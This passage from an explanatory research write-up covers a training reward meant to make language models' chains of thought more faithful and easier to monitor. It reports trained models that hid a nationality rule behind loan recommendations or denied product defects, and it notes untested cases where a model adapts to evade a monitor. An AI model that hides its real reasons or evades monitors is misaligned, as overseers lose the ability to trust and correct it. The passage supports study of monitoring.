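The monitor still improved there, partly because the model wrote fewer misleading plans. Before training, 68.8% of the partial chains of thought that led to safe answers on HarmBench included a plan to comply with the harmful request. After training, 23.6% did. The reasoning therefore predicted the model's decision better, though it may not have influenced it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* suggests that rewards like this one could be combined with its own method, which changes the training update to strengthen the reasoning's influence on the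 answer.

The reward also does little to make the reasoning disclose habits that rarely vary, because it compares attempts at the same prompt and rewards only information that distinguishes one attempt from another. The loan model that Arditi's team trained almost always followed its nationality rule, so nearly all of its attempts at one application would end in the same recommendation, whatever the reasoning mentioned. Naming the rule would therefore add almost nothing to the reward. The product-defect model was easier to repair in this respect because it sometimes disclosed defects and sometimes denied them.

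The method doesn't seem to make models much better at controlling their reasoning text. After adjustment for length, the compressed model's rate of following instructions about the form of its reasoning was 6.1%, and the repaired versions' rates were 6.0% and 7.0%. But the original model's rate was only 3.2%, so the repair did not reverse the increase that came with compression.

Anwar and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the gains last through further training or when a model adapts to evade a monitor. Ordinary reinforcement learning could gradually reduce the gains, because an outcome reward gives no credit for the extra information. Repeating the training after each such stage might help, but it would take much more computation on agents' tasks with many steps, because the method has to score each output after every attempt's reasoning.
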